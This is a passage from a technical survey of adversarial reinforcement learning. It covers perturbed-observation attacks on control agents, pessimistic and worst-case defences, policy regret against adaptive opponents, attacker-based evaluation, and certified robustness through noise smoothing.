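On a continuous grid where the agent has to find gold and avoid a bomb, the version with history scored between 114 and 177 under three kinds of attack with a budget of 0.5, while an agent trained with the sensitivity penalty scored between −100 and −68. In Pong, with changes of up to 15/255 of the brightness range, the diffusion version scored at least 19.3 out of 21, while the penalty agent scored about −21. These scores are averages over only ten episodes, and some grid scores varied widely.

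How much each part helped depended on the task. On the grid, the worst-case rule alone scored −71 and the recurrent network alone scored 46, but together they scored 176. In Pong, the worst-case rule alone scored −21, cleaning the image alone scored 18.8, and the two together scored 19.3, so nearly all of the protection came from cleaning the image.

Caution lowered scores only a little when nobody attacked. The slower and more thorough of two diffusion versions scored 19.9 in Pong and 28.8 in Freeway, while an ordinary agent scored 21 and 34. But none of the attackers took the agent's belief into account, and Sun and Zheng left designing one that does as an open problem.

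### Learning pessimistically or acting pessimistically

Applying the worst-case rule at every decision takes extra computation, which an agent in use could skip if pessimistic training alone made it robust. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (November 2026), Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng tested whether it does. They trained one set of value estimates with the pessimistic learning rule and another with the ordinary rule, collecting data under attack in both cases. They then tested each set with a "greedy" agent, which trusts its observation and takes the action with the highest estimate, and a "worst-case" agent, which uses the set of possible states.

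The main test was a five-by-five grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the score, gold adds 10, a bomb subtracts 10, and an episode ends after at most 1,000 steps. The adversary can show the agent its true cell or a neighbouring one. The table gives average scores over 500 training runs. "Own attackers" were trained against the same kind of agent. Those trained against worst-case agents could see the set of possible states. The last column gives each agent's lowest score against any of 21 attackers or with no attack.

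| Learning rule | Action rule | No attack | Own attackers | Lowest of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks in training | Greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

Pessimistic learning gave no protection without worst-case action. Switching from greedy to worst-case action improved the lowest score in 90% of runs with pessimistic estimates and 76% of runs with ordinary ones. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the action rule. The averages on this grid suggest a more even split, provided worst-case action is already in place. Switching the ordinary greedy agent to worst-case action raised the lowest score by 102 on average, and adding pessimistic learning raised it by another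 104.

The other two tasks support their conclusion more clearly. On a continuous grid, pessimistic learning added no measurable benefit. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps, the researchers applied worst-case action to an ordinary agent without further training. It scored 500 under both random noise and a search for damaging observations, compared with 291 and 300 respectively when it acted greedily. But the protection depended on the budget. In a smaller test with attacks on the pole sensors, doubling the budget lowered the worst-case agent's score from 500 to 140.

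The worst-case rule also relied heavily on memory in the continuous grid. An agent that used past observations to narrow its set of possible states scored 2.0 against an attacker that searched for the most damaging observation. An agent that considered every state near the current observation scored −26, worse than the ordinary agent's −21, because it guarded against too many states, including ones that memory would have ruled out.

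Attackers do more damage when they know what the agent remembers. On the five-by-five grid, the fully pessimistic agent scored −159 against its own attackers when they saw only the true cell, and −435 when they could also see its set of possible states. Many robustness tests use attackers that see only the true state, and these tests can seriously overstate the robustness of an agent with memory.

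Caution greatly reduced the agent's score on this grid. With no attacker, the fully pessimistic agent scored −687, and 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. Its observations were all true, but it could not rule out that some were false, so on average it still had 3.6 possible cells for its location. Some of these were often next to the bomb, so it kept avoiding moves that were safe. In 268 of the 500 runs, the agent did worse with no attacker than with any of the attackers.

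On these averages, the fully pessimistic agent does better than the ordinary one only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 80%. It gains 177 when its own attackers are present but loses 695 when they aren't. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a one-cell error is too large for such a small map. Results on the other tasks are consistent with this, since the pessimistic agent lost about 0.4 on the continuous grid and nothing in CartPole. The researchers suggest using the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or when the best two actions have similar estimates. This would also reduce computation, since the worst-case rule made each decision take 2 to 34 times as long.

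### Weighing the possibilities

An agent can be less cautious if it considers how likely each possible state is. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, train the agent to earn a high reward while keeping a particular kind of error small. The adversarial counterfactual error is the difference between the reward the agent would expect if its observation were true and nobody interfered, and the reward it should expect given its belief about the true state. In practice they minimise a simpler quantity that adds up the differences in immediate reward:

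$$\delta(\hat s,b) = R(\hat s,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(\hat s',b')\bigr].$$

Here $\hat s$ is the observation, $a$ is the agent's action, and $R(b,a)$ is the average immediate reward over the states in the belief $b$. A weight determines how much this error counts against ordinary reward during training.

The method forms a belief about the true state by estimating how well the current observation would serve an adversary in each possible state. Suppose two nearby states are possible, and showing this observation would change the agent's behaviour by 0.8 in either case, on a suitable scale. In the first state, the strongest available attack would change it by 1.0, so this observation is nearly the best choice for an adversary. In the second, another false observation would change it by 4.0, so an adversary would probably not have chosen this one. The method divides the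 actual change by the largest possible change, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. It then weights the states in proportion to $e^{0.8}$ and $e^{0.2}$, which gives them probabilities of 65% and 35%.

The table compares this method, A3B, with ordinary PPO training and WocaR. Each finished agent faced a learned attacker that was guided by a director and trained separately against that agent.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | WocaR, no attack | WocaR, attacked | A3B, no attack | A3B, attacked |
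|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | −388 | 5,220 | 4,148 | 5,538 | 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 427 | 4,594 | 3,895 | 5,341 | 4,931 |
| Hopper | 4,128 | 167 | 3,136 | 2,387 | 3,766 | 2,580 |
| Ant | 5,620 | −121 | 5,421 | 2,779 | 5,580 | 3,205 |

A3B did better than WocaR on every robot, with and without an attack. Without an attack, A3B's caution left its reward 9% below PPO's on Hopper and 4% below on HalfCheetah, but its reward was almost the same as PPO's on Ant and higher on Walker2d. The attackers trained for only 500 episodes, however, so stronger ones may exist.

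The method also relies on a guess about the adversary. An attacker that deliberately chose a less disruptive lie would make the agent's belief wrong, whereas Sun and Zheng's set, if the agent computes it exactly, contains the true state whatever the attacker does. A3B reasons about hidden states, but its main version forms its belief from the current observation alone. The trained agent is therefore memoryless, and an attacker needs no memory to do it the greatest possible damage. Belaire and colleagues also tested a version with a recurrent network that uses several past observations, which takes more computation. A full test of that version would need attackers that keep track of what the agent has seen.

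## Adversaries that respond to the agent's learning

Memory helps an agent work out what is happening within one episode. Many agents also keep learning from one episode to the next, and their opponents may adapt in response. Spammers reword their messages after each update to a spam filter, and human drivers behave differently around a self-driving car once they know how cautious it is. Most of the theory of such opponents allows them to have any aim, so it also covers some that aren't hostile.

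### Two kinds of regret

An agent's regret is the reward it lost by not following the best fixed policy. To calculate it, one has to decide whether the opponent would have behaved differently against that policy.

Let $V(\pi,\mu)$ be the agent's expected total reward in an episode when it uses policy $\pi$ and the opponent uses $\mu$. In episode $t$ the agent uses $\pi_t$, and the opponent responds with $\mu_t = f_t(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_t)$, where $f_t$ is its response rule. The opponent knows the agent's current policy in advance, but not the agent's random draws. After $T$ episodes, the two kinds of regret are

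$$\text{external regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V(\pi,\mu_t) - V(\pi_t,\mu_t)\bigr],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[V(\pi,f_t(\pi,\dots,\pi)) - V(\pi_t,\mu_t)\bigr].$$

External regret evaluates a policy $\pi$ against the opponent's actual behaviour, while policy regret evaluates it against how the opponent would have behaved if the agent had used $\pi$ from the start.

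A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much they can differ. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The table gives totals over 100 rounds.

| Agent's play | Reward earned | Best fixed move against the opponent's actual moves | External regret | Best fixed move, counting responses | Policy regret |
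|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 (defect) | 0 | 300 (cooperate) | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 (defect) | 200 | 300 (cooperate) | 0 |

An agent that always defects has no external regret, because defecting was the best reply to each move the opponent made. But the opponent defected only because the agent did. Over $T$ rounds the policy regret is $2T-4$, or about 2 per round. An agent that minimises external regret would learn to defect and earn about a third of what it could.

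### Which opponents an agent can learn to face

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) examines when an agent can reduce its average policy regret per episode to zero. In its games, both players see the true state, and the agent also sees the opponent's moves. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions the agent can choose from, and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The last column of the table assumes 10 states, 10 steps and 4 actions for each player.

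| Opponent | Policy regret after $T$ episodes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited memory of past policies | Grows in proportion to $T$ | Average regret never reaches zero |
| Limited memory, changing response rule | At least about $\sqrt{T(SA)^H}$ | $(SA)^H \approx 10^{16}$ |
| Limited memory, fixed response rule | At least about $\min\{T, A^{HS}\}$ | $A^{HS} \approx 10^{60}$ |
| Limited memory, fixed rule, similar responses to similar policies | At most about $\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial | Bound becomes informative after about 2 million episodes |

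An opponent with unlimited memory can punish the agent forever for its first choice. Suppose the agent has two policies, left and right, and is at least as likely to start with left as with right. The opponent makes the reward 1 in every episode if the agent started with right, and 0 if it started with left. The agent then loses at least $T/2$ on average, whatever it learns later. Its external regret is zero, since no other policy would have received more reward once the punishment had begun.

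An opponent that changes its rule between episodes can make learning very slow, even if it never responds to the agent. For example, a lock might have ten keys and open when the agent presses the right two in order. After the first press, a light turns green or red. In half of the episodes, chosen at random, green means that the first key was right, and the right pair earns a reward. In the other half, green means that the first key was wrong, and nothing earns a reward. Whatever the agent presses first, the light is green half the time, so it gives no clue and the agent may have to try all 100 pairs. If green always meant that the first key was right, 20 tries would be enough. Hiding a longer code takes more kinds of episode, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the code's length.

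The figure of $10^{16}$ comes from the $(SA)^H$ in Nguyen-Tang and Arora's summary, but their theorem gives $(SA/L)^L$ for an opponent that switches among $L$ policies, which is only about a million when $L=10$. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) proved the larger figure for an adversary who chooses new transition probabilities for each episode in advance. They found a task this hard and an algorithm whose regret matches the resulting lower bound up to logarithmic factors. At a million episodes per second, $10^{16}$ episodes would take over 300 years. The agent in their setting also needs memory within the episode, because it can sometimes tell from an early state which transitions are in force. In one example with five episodes, the best memoryless policy has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy with memory has zero loss.

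External regret is easier to keep low when the agent sees the opponent's policy as well as its moves. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, found that an agent that sees only the moves may need a number of episodes exponential in $H$, even if the opponent only alternates among $H$ memoryless policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, external regret against the best memoryless policy grows only as $\sqrt T$, since the agent can work out how much reward its other policies would have received against the revealed policy. This isn't enough for policy regret, because the revealed policy is a response to what the agent did, and the agent needs to know how the opponent would have responded to something else.

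That is why a fixed response rule isn't enough either. Suppose the opponent gives the agent a reward of 1 for using one secret policy and nothing otherwise. The opponent's rule never changes and needs no memory of earlier episodes. But the agent can find the secret policy only by trying policies one at a time, because even a policy that differs from it in a single choice gets nothing. With 4 choices in each of 10 states at each of 10 steps, there are $4^{100}$, or about $10^{60}$, deterministic policies.

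Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule out such opponents by requiring consistency. If two of the agent's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. (With a longer memory, the requirement applies to sequences of policies.) For an opponent that responds only to the current policy, the agent now has to learn just one response for each combination of step, state and action, or $10 \times 10 \times 4 = 400$ in the example. Their algorithm estimates these responses from the moves it sees and follows the policy that would earn the most if every uncertain quantity were as favourable as the data allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on its regret falls below the largest possible regret after about 2 million episodes. (The simplified bound in the paper contains $SA^2$ where the theorem implies $S^2A$; this estimate uses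 the theorem.)

An opponent that remembers the last $m$ policies is harder to learn about, because its response depends on a mixture of old and new ones. The agent therefore discards the data from the first $m-1$ episodes of each new policy, after which the opponent responds only to that policy. The resulting bound also grows if some states are very hard to reach, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora don't know whether this is avoidable.

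They argue that consistency is natural for an opponent that pursues its own interests, but an opponent that plans ahead can easily violate it. Suppose an adversary can send a robot down either of two corridors, and the robot handles the left one well and the right one badly, so the adversary sends it right. If training then reverses the robot's strengths, the adversary should send it left, even though the robot's behavior at the fork hasn't changed.

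### Why a purely hostile adversary is easier

Now suppose the adversary always plays a best response to the agent's current policy, so the agent earns $\min_\mu V(\pi,\mu)$ whenever it uses $\pi$. The best fixed policy then earns

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_\mu V(\pi,\mu)$$

per episode, which is the equilibrium value of the game. Policy regret becomes the total shortfall from $v^*$, and minimising it is the familiar problem of preparing for the worst case. Nguyen-Tang and Arora point out that a known algorithm keeps this shortfall to the order of $\sqrt T$. It does so whatever the adversary does, so even unlimited memory doesn't let an adversary hold the agent's long-run average below $v^*$.

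This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the opponents used to prove them sometimes let the agent get reward. The opponent with the secret policy could hold the agent to zero every time, but it gives reward when the agent plays one particular policy. A purely hostile adversary would never give reward, so the agent would have no better policy to find and no regret.

The hard part is therefore to score more than the equilibrium value when the opponent allows it. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium mixture averages 0 per game, while always playing paper averages 0.5. The equilibrium is enough for an agent that only needs protection, but an agent that must also do well against weak or occasional attacks has to learn about its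 opponent, and then the lower bounds apply.

### When the state is partly hidden

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to games in which each player sees only a noisy signal of the state. As before, the opponent remembers the last $m$ policies and follows a fixed rule, but a smoothness condition replaces consistency. At each point in an episode, the opponent's own history implies a prediction of the agent's next action. If the action probabilities predicted under two policies differ by a total of $d$, the probabilities of the opponent's moves in response to those policies may differ by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. With $L=2$, a change of 0.05 in the predictions can change the response by at most 0.1.

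The signals must also be informative enough that any two possible descriptions of the game's dynamics lead to noticeably different observations within a few steps, whatever the opponent does. Otherwise, learning the dynamics could take an exponential amount of data.

The algorithm divides training into epochs and uses one policy in each:

1. Find all the models of the game and the opponent that explain the data almost as well as the best-fitting one.
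2. Choose the policy and the model that together promise the highest reward.
3. Play this policy for $m-1$ episodes and discard the data, so that the opponent adjusts fully.
4. Keep playing it for at most $2^e$ more episodes in epoch $e$, and stop early if the data clearly contradict the chosen model.

A million episodes take only about 20 epochs if none ends early, so the agent rarely changes policy. This is important because each change requires a new adjustment period. Arora shows that if epochs could not end early, the agent could spend a constant fraction of all its episodes on a policy that it chose for a false reason.

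Policy regret then grows as $\sqrt{d_E T}$, up to logarithmic and other problem-dependent factors. Here $d_E$, which is based on the Eluder dimension, measures how many different policies the agent may have to try before it can predict the results of the rest from its data.

A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $T$ and $d_E$. The proof uses a game with $d$ routes, one of which gives a reward slightly more often than the others. If that route's advantage is $\Delta$, the agent needs about $1/\Delta^2$ attempts on each route to identify it, or $d/\Delta^2$ in total. When $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{d/T}$, the search takes about all $T$ episodes, and the agent loses about $T\Delta = \sqrt{dT}$ in reward. The state is fully visible in this game and the opponent does nothing, so the difficulty is purely statistical.

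The rate is much better than an exponential one, but the other factors can be enormous. In the earlier example with 10 possible signals for each player, if two consecutive signals are enough to distinguish any two models, Arora's bound for small games becomes informative only after about 30 trillion episodes. That figure leaves out constants, logarithms and the terms for the opponent's own complexity. The planning step is also intractable in general.

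Arora also covers opponents whose memory fades gradually. If the influence of old policies shrinks by a tenth each episode, a run of a million episodes needs an adjustment period of about 145 episodes in each epoch.

### Forgiving opponents and vulnerable steps

In a repeated game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agent may also want to compare itself with strategies that respond to the opponent. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a form of policy regret that allows this comparison and lets the comparison strategy change slowly. Two players who copy each other's last move have low regret by this measure and earn 3 per round, although their external regret keeps growing.

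The average regret can't fall to zero in general unless both the opponents and the comparison strategy have imperfect memories. Limiting memory to the last few rounds isn't enough, because players can record earlier events in their own moves. For example, an opponent might remember only the previous round and cooperate only if both players cooperated in it. If the agent defects once, this opponent will defect forever, because each of its defections leads to the next.

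Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore require the influence of past rounds to shrink exponentially. This excludes opponents that always copy the last move, but allows ones that copy it most of the time. One of their algorithms guarantees low regret against deviations in a single round, but it needs a much stronger restriction. With two players, no change in the history may alter the probability of any move by more than a factor of 8/7. An opponent that cooperates half the time after one history must cooperate between 44% and 56% of the time after any other, so it hardly responds to past play. Another algorithm allows stronger responses but requires the opponent's strategy to change slowly.

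Another way to make learning feasible is to limit where the adversary can act. For instance, a communication network might have one vulnerable router but otherwise behave predictably. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) lets the adversary choose the transitions at only $\Lambda$ of the $H$ steps. Its algorithm learns a separate plan for each possible outcome of the vulnerable steps. The agent's actions after a given outcome have predictable consequences, even though the adversary decides how often that outcome occurs.

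The regret is then exponential in $\Lambda$ rather than $H$. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive, it is at most about $H\sqrt{T(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the bound becomes informative after about 1,600 episodes with one vulnerable step and 64,000 with two, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$. These results concern external regret, so they don't account for an adversary who would have acted differently against another policy.

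### Choosing among prepared policies

An agent can also adapt after its main training. A policy trained against the strongest attack is often too cautious when attacks are weak or absent. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROTECTED, a method in which the agent keeps several policies and learns during use which of them works best. The method addresses false observations in the standard SA-MDP.

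Liu, Deng and colleagues first showed that the agent can't efficiently learn the best of all possible policies during use. If the attacker shows the same meaningless observation at every step, the agent may have to find the right sequence of actions by trial and error, out of about a million sequences when there are two actions and 20 steps. The proof assumes the attacker can make states with very different consequences look the same, so it may not apply when perturbations are small and nearby states behave alike.

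With a small set of $n$ policies, the task becomes a bandit problem. An agent using the EXP3 algorithm draws one policy at random for each episode, observes the total reward, and gives more weight to policies that have done well. It divides each observed reward by the probability of drawing that policy. For example, if a policy with a 20% chance earns 3,000, the agent records 15,000 for it and zero for the others. Each policy's recorded total is then correct on average, even though the agent tries only one per episode.

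With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the average regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{n\ln n}{T}}.$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the highest possible reward. The full regret also includes a gap, the most that any policy outside the set could gain over the best policy in it against some attacker.

To keep both the set and the gap small, the training looks for policies that aren't dominated. A set dominates a policy if some random mixture of its members does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose there are two attackers and four policies:

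| Policy | Reward against attacker 1 | Reward against attacker 2 | Reward if each attacker is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 |

An equal mixture of A and B earns 6 against either attacker, so this mixture dominates C. No mixture of A and B dominates D, which is the best choice when the two attackers are equally likely.

Training adds one policy per round, searching for the one that most improves on the existing set against some attacker. Starting with A, it would add B for a gain of 8, then D for a gain of 1, and then stop. In practice, a learning algorithm trains the new policy while an attacker learns to maximise that policy's advantage over the old ones. Because the attacker maximises this advantage instead of minimising the agent's reward, the set also prepares the agent for weaker attacks.

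If every round can be solved exactly, the gap falls below any chosen threshold after finitely many rounds. If each round also has a unique solution, the method needs at most one round more than the number of policies in the smallest set with no gap. But that set can be huge. Liu, Deng and colleagues constructed a task with two states, two actions and $H$ steps in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies has a gap of at least 1/4. At each step the attacker either reports the true state or swaps the two states, and each sequence of these choices calls for a different policy. Ten steps would require 1,024 policies to bring the gap below 1/4, but a gap of 1/4 is small compared with the maximum reward of 10, so the theorem leaves open whether far fewer policies would do nearly as well.

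In the experiments, five policies were enough for good results. The table compares PROTECTED with WocaR, which was the strongest of three earlier methods on most robots. The scores under attack come from the most damaging of 108 learned attackers, each guided by a director.

| Robot | WocaR, no attack | PROTECTED, no attack | WocaR, attacked | PROTECTED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
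| Walker2d | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

Under attack, PROTECTED scored much higher than the earlier methods on Walker2d and Ant, but its leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah were small compared with the variation between episodes. Against another learned attack on HalfCheetah, it scored 5,089, below WocaR's 5,365. Sets of three policies did nearly as well as sets of five or seven. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier methods.

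The agent identified the best policy against an unknown, fixed attacker within 800 episodes, but this is useful only if the agent can survive that many. On Ant, it also received more reward than the earlier methods when attacks switched on and off at regular or random intervals.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker chooses its strategy for an episode before the agent draws a policy. The gap also covers only attackers that choose false observations based on the true state, the time step and a random signal. An attacker that watched the agent's first few moves might recognise which policy was in use and exploit its weakness. EXP3 would still find the best policy in the set, but even that policy might do badly.

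Most importantly, the guarantee concerns external regret. Suppose the agent has a fast policy and a cautious one, and the attacker strikes only in episodes that follow a use of the fast policy. The fast policy earns 5 without an attack and 1 under attack, while the cautious policy earns 3 without an attack and 0 under attack. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the fast policy earns more in any single episode, whether or not the attacker strikes. EXP3 would therefore come to favour it and earn about 1 per episode, although always being cautious would earn 3. The attacks in the switching experiments followed a schedule or were random, so the results don't show how the agent copes with an attacker who responds to its choices.

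### From small games to altered sensor readings

The positive results for adaptive opponents are hard to apply to a robot whose sensor readings an adversary alters. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm records how the opponent moves in each state, but the robot sees neither the true state nor the adversary's choice, and it may not know that anyone is attacking it.

One could describe an observation attack as one of Arora's partly hidden games by treating the false reading as part of the hidden state. Observations would then have to remain informative whatever the adversary did. That condition fails if the adversary can show the same reading in every state. It may hold when perturbations are small, but the smoothness condition would still exclude many attackers. A planning attacker may change its behaviour now because the agent will act differently later, as in the example of the two corridors.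 An attacker's best response can also switch abruptly when two attacks do almost the same damage.

Scale is less of an obstacle in theory than it was. In *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ in a wide class of large games, using a condition related to the Eluder dimension instead of a count of states. The result assumes this condition, and verifying it for a deep neural network and a learned attacker is a separate problem.

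The lower bounds carry over more easily, because hiding the state and the opponent's moves can only make learning harder. But they describe the worst possible tasks, and training a walking robot with slightly wrong sensor readings may be much easier.

The most practical lesson for deployed agents is probably to choose from a small set of policies and switch between them infrequently. Choosing among five prepared policies avoids searching through $10^{60}$, even if the attacker's responses follow no pattern. If the attacker remembers the last few episodes, the agent can keep each policy for a block of episodes and judge it by its average reward over the block. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced this method for bandit problems in 2012. In the example with the fast and cautious policies, blocks of 20 episodes would give the fast policy an average of at most 1.2 and the cautious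 one at least 2.85, so the agent would learn to be cautious. Blocks slow learning, because 800 episodes now provide only 40 comparisons, and no block is long enough if the attacker never forgets earlier episodes.

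## Testing and certifying agents against adversaries that adapt

An agent's designer wants to know how much reward it would still earn under the worst permitted attack. Nobody can compute this exactly outside small problems, but researchers can bound it from both sides. The agent's reward under any known attack is an upper bound, as the results with coupled attacks illustrated. A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can push the reward below some level, so it gives a lower bound.

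In a hypothetical example, an agent earns a reward of 3,000 undisturbed, 2,600 under a simple attack and 1,900 under a stronger one, and a certificate guarantees 1,100. Its worst-case reward is therefore between 1,100 and 1,900. The agent is good enough for a job that requires 1,000 but not for one that requires 2,000. If the job requires 1,500, the designer needs a stronger attack or a tighter certificate to find out.

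### Training new attackers for every agent

An attack that someone fixed in advance usually overstates robustness, because the agent's training may have removed the one weakness it exploits and left others. Careful evaluators therefore train new attackers against each finished agent. Three methods are common:

- Robust Sarsa learns how much reward the agent can expect after each action in each state. It then searches for a false observation that makes the agent choose an action with a low value.
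- SA-RL uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary like ATLA's, but against a finished agent. It treats the agent as part of the environment, so it doesn't need to know the agent's internal parameters.
- PA-AD also uses reinforcement learning, but to train a director like the one in the mixed attacks on robots.

Robust Sarsa chooses each false observation as if the agent will act normally afterwards, while SA-RL can learn a sequence of false observations. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa made ordinary agents stop moving and earn less than a tenth of their usual reward. SA-RL made them run backwards and earn a large negative reward.

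Andam and colleagues used all three methods in their September 2026 study of sensitivity penalties and related training methods. The table gives the number of attackers and the computing time for one training method on one robot. The last column shows how often each attack did the most damage across eight training methods and three robots.

| Attack | Attackers | Processor-hours | Most damaging |
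|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 432 | 172 | 13 of 24 |
| SA-RL | 600 | 275 | 8 of 24 |
| PA-AD | 1,296 | 935 | 3 of 24 |

A perfect SA-RL attacker would always do at least as much damage as Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa did the most damage in over half of the cases, so the other attackers often failed to find the best attack. Some of the attackers without a tight change limit also failed to find it in the coupled experiments. Many of the differences were small, but some were not. One agent on Walker2d scored 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and 1,603 under PA-AD, so an evaluator who ran only Robust Sarsa, which needs the least compute, would have overestimated the agent's worst score by at least 66%.

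The full set of attacks took 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one robot, or about 58 days on one processor, while training one of the agents took only two to three hours. The whole comparison took 33,168 processor-hours. The amount of computation needed for the attacks helps explain why earlier studies used far fewer attackers, such as 30, 50 or 216.

On HalfCheetah, an agent trained only with WocaR's worst-case objective scored 5,666 when undisturbed and −89 under the strongest attack. Adding the sensitivity penalty raised the score under that attack to 4,397. Andam and colleagues' theory helps explain the improvement, because their bound on the loss under attack contains both WocaR's objective and the penalty.

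Even these scores may be too favourable. The researchers trained several agents with each method and reported the one that did best under attack, so they used the same attacks to choose the agent and to score it. They also averaged only the middle half of the episode scores, so an agent that fell over in a fifth of its episodes could get the same score as one that never fell.

These attackers all respond only to the current state, so an agent with memory needs a harder test. If the adversary responds to the agent's learning, the test has to run for many episodes while the agent keeps learning, not just attack a frozen agent.

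### A benchmark with simpler attacks

Researchers often write their own attack code, which makes their results hard to compare. In *RoAd-RL* (June 2026), Mohan, Kriegl and Schön introduced a shared software library and benchmark. They trained six agents, using three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on each of two tasks, a simulated lunar landing and motorway driving. They tested these agents with different attacks and defences in 192 configurations, running 600 episodes for each.

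The benchmark's three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, each use the gradient of the agent's network to find a damaging change to the current observation. None learns from whole episodes, and the benchmark has no joint, temporally coupled or adaptive adversaries. Mohan and colleagues leave for future work certificates, teams of agents, and attacks that have no access to the network.

Scores are relative to the same agent without an attack or defence, averaged over a range of budgets. On the landing task, PGD reduced the SAC agent's score to 0.59. Averaging the last three observations raised it to 0.75. This may overstate the value of averaging, because the attack computes its perturbation from the agent's network alone, before the defence processes the observation. An attacker that knew about the averaging could apply the same perturbation for three steps, and the average would then contain the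 full perturbation.

Some other results are little use for judging robustness. Without a defence, the PPO agent on the landing task scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, so the attacks helped it. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a poorly trained agent that benefited from the noise. The PPO agent on the motorway scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence, as an agent that ignores its observations would.

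Several defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered the DQN agent's landing score to about −2, while the worst attack on the undefended agent lowered it only to 0.79.

### A guarantee from added noise

No number of failed attacks proves that an agent is safe. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a proof by having the agent add random noise to its own observations. At every step, the agent draws a number from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each reading, adds it to the reading, and acts on the result. The adversary adds a shift $\delta_t$ to the observation at step $t$, within a budget for the whole episode:

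$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2} \;\le\; B.$$

The adversary may divide the budget between steps in any way. It may also use everything that has happened so far, including the noise the agent has already drawn, but it has no access to the next draw.

The noise helps because a small shift looks much like an ordinary random draw. Suppose an agent takes one reading whose true value is 0, with noise of $\sigma=1$. It succeeds if the noisy reading is below 1.28, which happens 90% of the time. If an attacker adds 0.5, the agent succeeds only when the noise is below 0.78, which happens 78% of the time. Another agent might succeed when the noisy reading is between −1.645 and 1.645. It also succeeds 90% of the time without an attack, but the same attack lowers that only to 86%.

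The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, implies that the most fragile agent succeeds on the readings whose likelihood the attack reduces by the largest factor. For a shift in one direction, these are all the readings on one side of a cut-off, as in the first example. Any agent that succeeds 90% of the time undisturbed will therefore succeed at least 78% of the time under this attack.

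### When the adversary reacts to the noise

The same argument works for several readings if the adversary chooses all its shifts in advance, because the noise spreads equally in every direction and only the overall length of the shifts matters. But in an episode, the agent's first action may reveal its first noisy reading. The adversary could then choose to shift the second reading only when the first was high. This moves part of the joint distribution of the two readings and leaves the rest in place, so the result is no longer a bell curve around a new centre. The usual proof doesn't apply, because it compares two bell curves of the same shape.

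Kumar and colleagues repaired the argument with an adaptive version of the lemma. The proof has three steps:

1. Replace any adversary that randomises with one that doesn't. The damage from random choices is an average, so some fixed set of choices does at least as much.
2. Let the adversary spend any leftover budget at the last step. This can't improve the worst case for the agent.
3. Work backwards and merge the shifts. Once the earlier events are fixed, the remaining noise is again an ordinary bell curve, and only the length of the remaining shifts matters. Shifts of 0.3 and 0.4 at consecutive steps can therefore become a single shift of 0.5 at the earlier step, since $0.3^2+0.4^2=0.5^2$.

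Repeating the third step moves the whole budget to the first reading, where the one-reading calculation applies. If the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any permitted attack

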